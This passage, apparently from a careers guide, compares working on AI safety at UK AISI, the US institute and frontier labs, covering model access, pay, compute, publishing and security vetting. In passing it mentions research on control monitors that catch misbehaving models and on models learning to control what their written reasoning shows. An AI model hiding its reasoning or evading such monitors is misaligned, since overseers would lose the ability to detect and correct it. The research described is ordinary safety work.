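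Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers, partly through Inspect, its open-source testing software, which evaluators in several countries already use. They also suggest more research on verification (ways to check what AI developers are doing) and on tracing the actions of AI agents. They think the institute could be an honest broker on these subjects because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. No lab or foreign government could stop most of this work by withholding a model.

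This is a good argument for having other projects under way when access fails, but a weaker one for giving up early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and researchers eventually need to try new testing methods on the newest models. Staff time is also limited, and the authors warn against overstretching the technical team. Building an industry of testers would go beyond the institute's current remit, so ministers would first have to agree to widen it.

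## How access bears on the choice of employer

Researchers who have compared labs and institutes as places to work disagree about how much safety work requires access that only a lab can give. Most who have written about this had a personal stake in the answer.

### The case for a lab

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* is a blog post by a researcher who was about to join a lab's safety team. This gave the researcher a reason to favour labs, but the post gives the drawbacks at least as much space as the benefits.

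According to the post, many kinds of safety research go much better with direct access to frontier models and the infrastructure to work with them, such as testing models against specific threats and building deliberately misaligned models to try safety techniques on. Labs also have plenty of computing power, and money for contractors and data labellers.

Lab staff also benefit from seeing how their company designs and releases its models, and they can easily get their results to the people building the next one. An outsider has to hope that those people will read the work, trust it and change what they are doing. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is little time for that to happen.

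Commenters disputed part of this. One lab researcher wrote that experiments small enough to run elsewhere are no more efficient inside a lab, where it is often most productive to avoid the company's own software. Another replied that labs have far more computing power per researcher, so their staff can run more small experiments as well as larger ones, and that staff can also get quick help from leading researchers. Neither claimed that the labs' software was much of an advantage.

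The drawbacks mostly concern independence. Lab staff may find it hard to publish papers, work with outsiders or speak publicly about AI safety, although the restrictions vary widely between labs and teams. Most new hires will probably work on somebody else's research agenda. The commenter who was sceptical about lab software reported a "shocking amount of research freedom", but thought this was unusual.

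Labs' safety teams also have many more applicants than places. If the next candidate would have used the same access almost as well, taking the job adds little. One commenter objected that the next candidate might care less about safety. Either way, the case for joining a lab is strongest for someone who wants to run a particular experiment that the team otherwise wouldn't.

### The case for the British institute

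Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he started at UK AISI in April 2024. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that technical work close to policy was even more short-staffed than the rest of AI safety. He was also uneasy that safety work in labs speeds up AI progress as well as making it safer. At the time, he thought he was largely giving up technical safety research, because he believed most of the work worth doing belonged in a lab, where researchers had deeper access to models and could work at a larger scale.

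Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving called this "a bad take". He still thinks some work goes most smoothly inside a company, such as full-scale reinforcement learning and research that needs full white-box access to the newest models. He says his mistake was to assume that this work was the important part of safety research. He thinks labs' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of "groupthink", and that these may not be enough.

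UK AISI's work on control supports his point. When the institute began this research, no developer had defences against its own models, so researchers simulated some and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors to catch misbehaving models. Researchers could clearly make progress before there was a real system to study, though this doesn't prove that outside research caused the labs to act.

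Irving has reasons to favour the institute and independent research. His first essay ended with a hiring appeal, and he wrote the second while recruiting a successor and preparing to found an alignment nonprofit. His concessions about lab access are therefore more persuasive than his praise for the alternatives. He was also a senior adviser working across most of UK AISI's research teams, and a junior researcher who runs experiments every day would probably feel the limits on access more.

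Joseph Bloom, who leads UK AISI's model transparency team, made a different case while hiring for it. Speaking for himself, he argued that if politicians become willing to act on AI, a government that understands monitoring and auditing could have great influence. Even if they don't, he said, the institute can push labs towards better practices by showing where their safeguards fail. He also said his team records its expectations before running experiments and keeps observations separate from conclusions.

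Bloom also thinks the institute has good incentives. Its staff can't have significant conflicts of interest, and many of its senior people could work at a lab but choose not to. He acknowledges that some junior staff may want lab jobs later, but thinks the pressures to overstate and understate risks roughly cancel out. This last claim is hard to check, and the institute depends on the labs' goodwill, which gives it a reason not to antagonise them. Lab employees who own shares in their company have a more direct conflict of interest.

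### Which kinds of research need a lab

Research on how to change training needs lab access most. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* advert is for a researcher to study how each stage of training affects how easy a model's written reasoning is to monitor. The researcher may also apply new monitoring methods to the company's largest training runs. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* advert describes another team, which works on the earlier stages and tracks how and when unsafe behaviours emerge.

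Institute researchers can't repeat a frontier model's training with one step changed, but they can try some techniques on open-weight models. One project that AISI suggests for Bloom's team is to attack "inoculation prompting", in which developers ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unprompted. However, the original developer has already done most of an open-weight model's training, and a technique that works on that model might fail in a much larger training run.

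In interpretability, the study of how models work internally, access limits research on behaviour that doesn't appear in open models, but not the invention of better tools. A researcher can develop methods on open-weight models, and the institute looks for engineers who can do this with models too large to fit in one machine's memory. Only someone inside the lab, on a team with the right permissions, can readily check whether those methods work on the newest closed model.

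Comparing models from different companies is the main kind of work that lab staff lack the access to do. UK AISI can do it as long as several labs keep sharing their models.

Researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities usually need enough time with a suitable version of the model more than they need its weights. Labs do their own testing before release, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advert lists assessments of a model's most worrying properties as part of the work. But an outside tester is better placed to argue publicly that a company should not have released a model.

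Access hardly matters for alignment theory. The lab post names the Alignment Research Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both nonprofits, as places for highly theoretical work that labs tend not to do. A theorist mainly needs good colleagues and the freedom to choose problems, so a nonprofit or university might suit them better than a lab or an institute.

Advising ministers depends more on access to officials than on access to model weights. In his first days at the institute, Irving helped word the Seoul commitments, the safety promises that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in South Korea. He says the institute's findings on Mythos also received wide attention in the British and other governments. Advisers need some first-hand experience of the newest models to be credible, but pre-release testing can provide that. A lab employee can brief ministers too, but represents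 a company with a commercial interest in what they decide.

Lab access is decisive for research on training and for interpretability work on the newest models. How much weight a researcher should give it when choosing an employer depends partly on what they think will make AI safe. If that requires changing how labs train their models, and there is little time to work out how, a lab's advantage is large. Someone who shares Irving's doubts about the labs' current strategies has more reason to work elsewhere.

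### Two hypothetical researchers

Ruth and Owen are hypothetical researchers who both study why people are finding it harder to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

Ruth wants to know which rewards during training teach a model to control what it writes. She plans to train four copies of a model with different rewards and test each at ten points during training, which gives her 40 measurements. At an institute that received two snapshots of a finished model, she would have two measurements and no control over the rewards. She could run the full study on an open-weight model, but she suspects that the effect is much weaker in older systems. Ruth chooses a lab, though she would have little reason to go there if it only let her test finished models.

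Owen wants to know whether every company's models are becoming harder to monitor, and whether the government should make companies report it. He plans to compare two generations of models from three companies. He needs raw reasoning from all six models, and a lab could ordinarily give him only its own two, so he chooses UK AISI. If one company withheld its next model, he could still compare the other two companies' models. If only one company were willing to share its models' reasoning, he would do better to work there, where he could study the same models in more depth.

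### Pay

Owen would give up at least £165,000 a year before tax by taking a Level 4 job at UK AISI instead of a similar job at Anthropic in London, where the lowest advertised salary is £260,000. UK AISI expected to hire for Bloom's team at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for exceptional candidates. Its *Expression of Interest* notice gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical offers, including an allowance on top of base salary.

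The table shows advertised pay in 2026. The Google DeepMind figure comes from Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

| Employer and work | Location | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Level 4 | London | £85,000–£95,000 |
| UK AISI, Level 5 | London | £105,000–£115,000 |
| UK AISI, Level 7 | London | £145,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment science | London | £260,000–£370,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment science | San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 |
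| OpenAI, monitoring of reasoning | San Francisco | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment | San Francisco | $295,000–$500,000 |
| Google DeepMind, safety engineering | United States | $174,000–$252,000 |

These jobs may require different levels of experience. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer equity, which could be worth a great deal or very little. UK AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, about £13,700 a year at Level 4, but this closes only a small part of the pay gap.

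The gap has also grown. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised the London job at £250,000 to £270,000, and the top of the range has since risen by £100,000.

### Compute and freedom to publish

UK AISI promises "ample compute", and the labs are known to be well supplied, but neither AISI nor the labs publish how much an individual researcher can use. This matters because a large total doesn't help a researcher who has to wait weeks for a share of it.

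AI labs and government institutes both offer chances to publish. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* advert is for a team that publishes its research and builds promising techniques into the company's models. UK AISI offers the chance to publish and to pursue research "without product pressure". Neither employer's adverts explain who can block a paper. UK AISI has no product to protect, but it handles labs' confidential information and material relevant to national security, so its researchers will probably face some limits too.

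Restrictions can last after someone leaves an employer. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Civil servants have to remain politically impartial, which could restrict a researcher who wants to campaign for a particular AI law.

### Who can apply, and where they would work

UK AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and can sponsor visas. There are exceptions, such as a chemical and biological security job listed on Effective Altruism's board that is open only to UK nationals.

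All successful candidates at UK AISI need a criminal record check and basic security clearance. The institute also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Only some roles need the highest level of vetting, which usually requires at least ten years. A foreign researcher could therefore get a job at the institute but not qualify for all of its work.

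Bloom's team expects people in person three days a week. The institute is in London, but some staff can work from government offices in cities such as Edinburgh, Cardiff and Bristol. OpenAI also expects three days a week, in San Francisco. Anthropic generally asks staff to spend only a quarter of their working time in the office, and it sponsors visas. But its London alignment team is hiring for just two research areas, control and stress-testing, and the company is prioritizing hiring in San Francisco, so a researcher who wants to stay in Britain has a narrower choice of lab work than the salary table suggests.

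### The American institute

CAISSI is barely an option for now. It employs only US citizens, who generally have to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page. On 19 November 2026, the page still listed all six teams as not hiring; NIST had last updated it on 30 September.

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* notice invited a wide range of AI experts to get involved. CAISI also advertised technical jobs under a special hiring authority for occupations in which NIST had a "severe shortage of candidates". The shortage may not have ended, since in November 2026 ABC News carried a report that the institute had lost staff.

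One possible way in is a research associateship with the applied systems team, through a National Academies programme with application cycles in February and August. That team studies how AI performs in real use. Associates might not see unreleased models, because NIST describes a different team, frontier assessment, as working with labs on pre-deployment evaluations.

CAISSI still publishes some work. On 24 November it released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do with AI's help. The guide covers methods and doesn't replace the missing reports on particular models.

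### Moving between the two

The choice between a government institute and a lab doesn't have to be permanent. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* notes that Jade Leung, formerly OpenAI's governance lead, is now UK AISI's chief technology officer. Jasmine Wang moved in the other direction, from UK AISI to OpenAI. UK AISI also employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

Moving from a lab to the institute can be harder than it looks. Someone used to lab pay may struggle to accept a large cut, and equity that vests over several years gives them a reason to stay. The institute's conflict-of-interest rules might require them to deal with any shares they still hold. A British researcher who spends several years in San Francisco may lack the recent UK residence needed for some vetting.

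*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, urges people to be willing to leave if they conclude that their work is harmful. The original version suggested saving enough to live on for at least 6 to 12 months. 80,000 Hours thought that skills and connections generally mattered more early in a career than the direct effect of the work. A junior researcher might therefore choose the team with the best mentor, even if another team has somewhat better access.

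### Questions for either employer

Candidates will learn more by asking about a team's most recent project than about the employer's general policy. They could ask:

- Which version of the model did the team use, and were its safeguards on? Could researchers compare several checkpoints from training?
- Which of the last five relevant models did the team not get to use, and why?
- How many working days did the team have before release? Could it keep using the same version afterwards?
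- What did people work on the last time they lost access to a model?
- Could researchers see raw reasoning, log-probabilities and activations? Could they fine-tune the model or change part of its training?
- Who could tell the team what was in the training data?
- How much computing power can someone at this level use without special approval, and how long does approval take?
- Who has to approve a paper, and can the lab that supplied the model delay or change it?
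- What finished work did the team want to publish in the past year but couldn't?
- What will I be free to say about the work after I leave?
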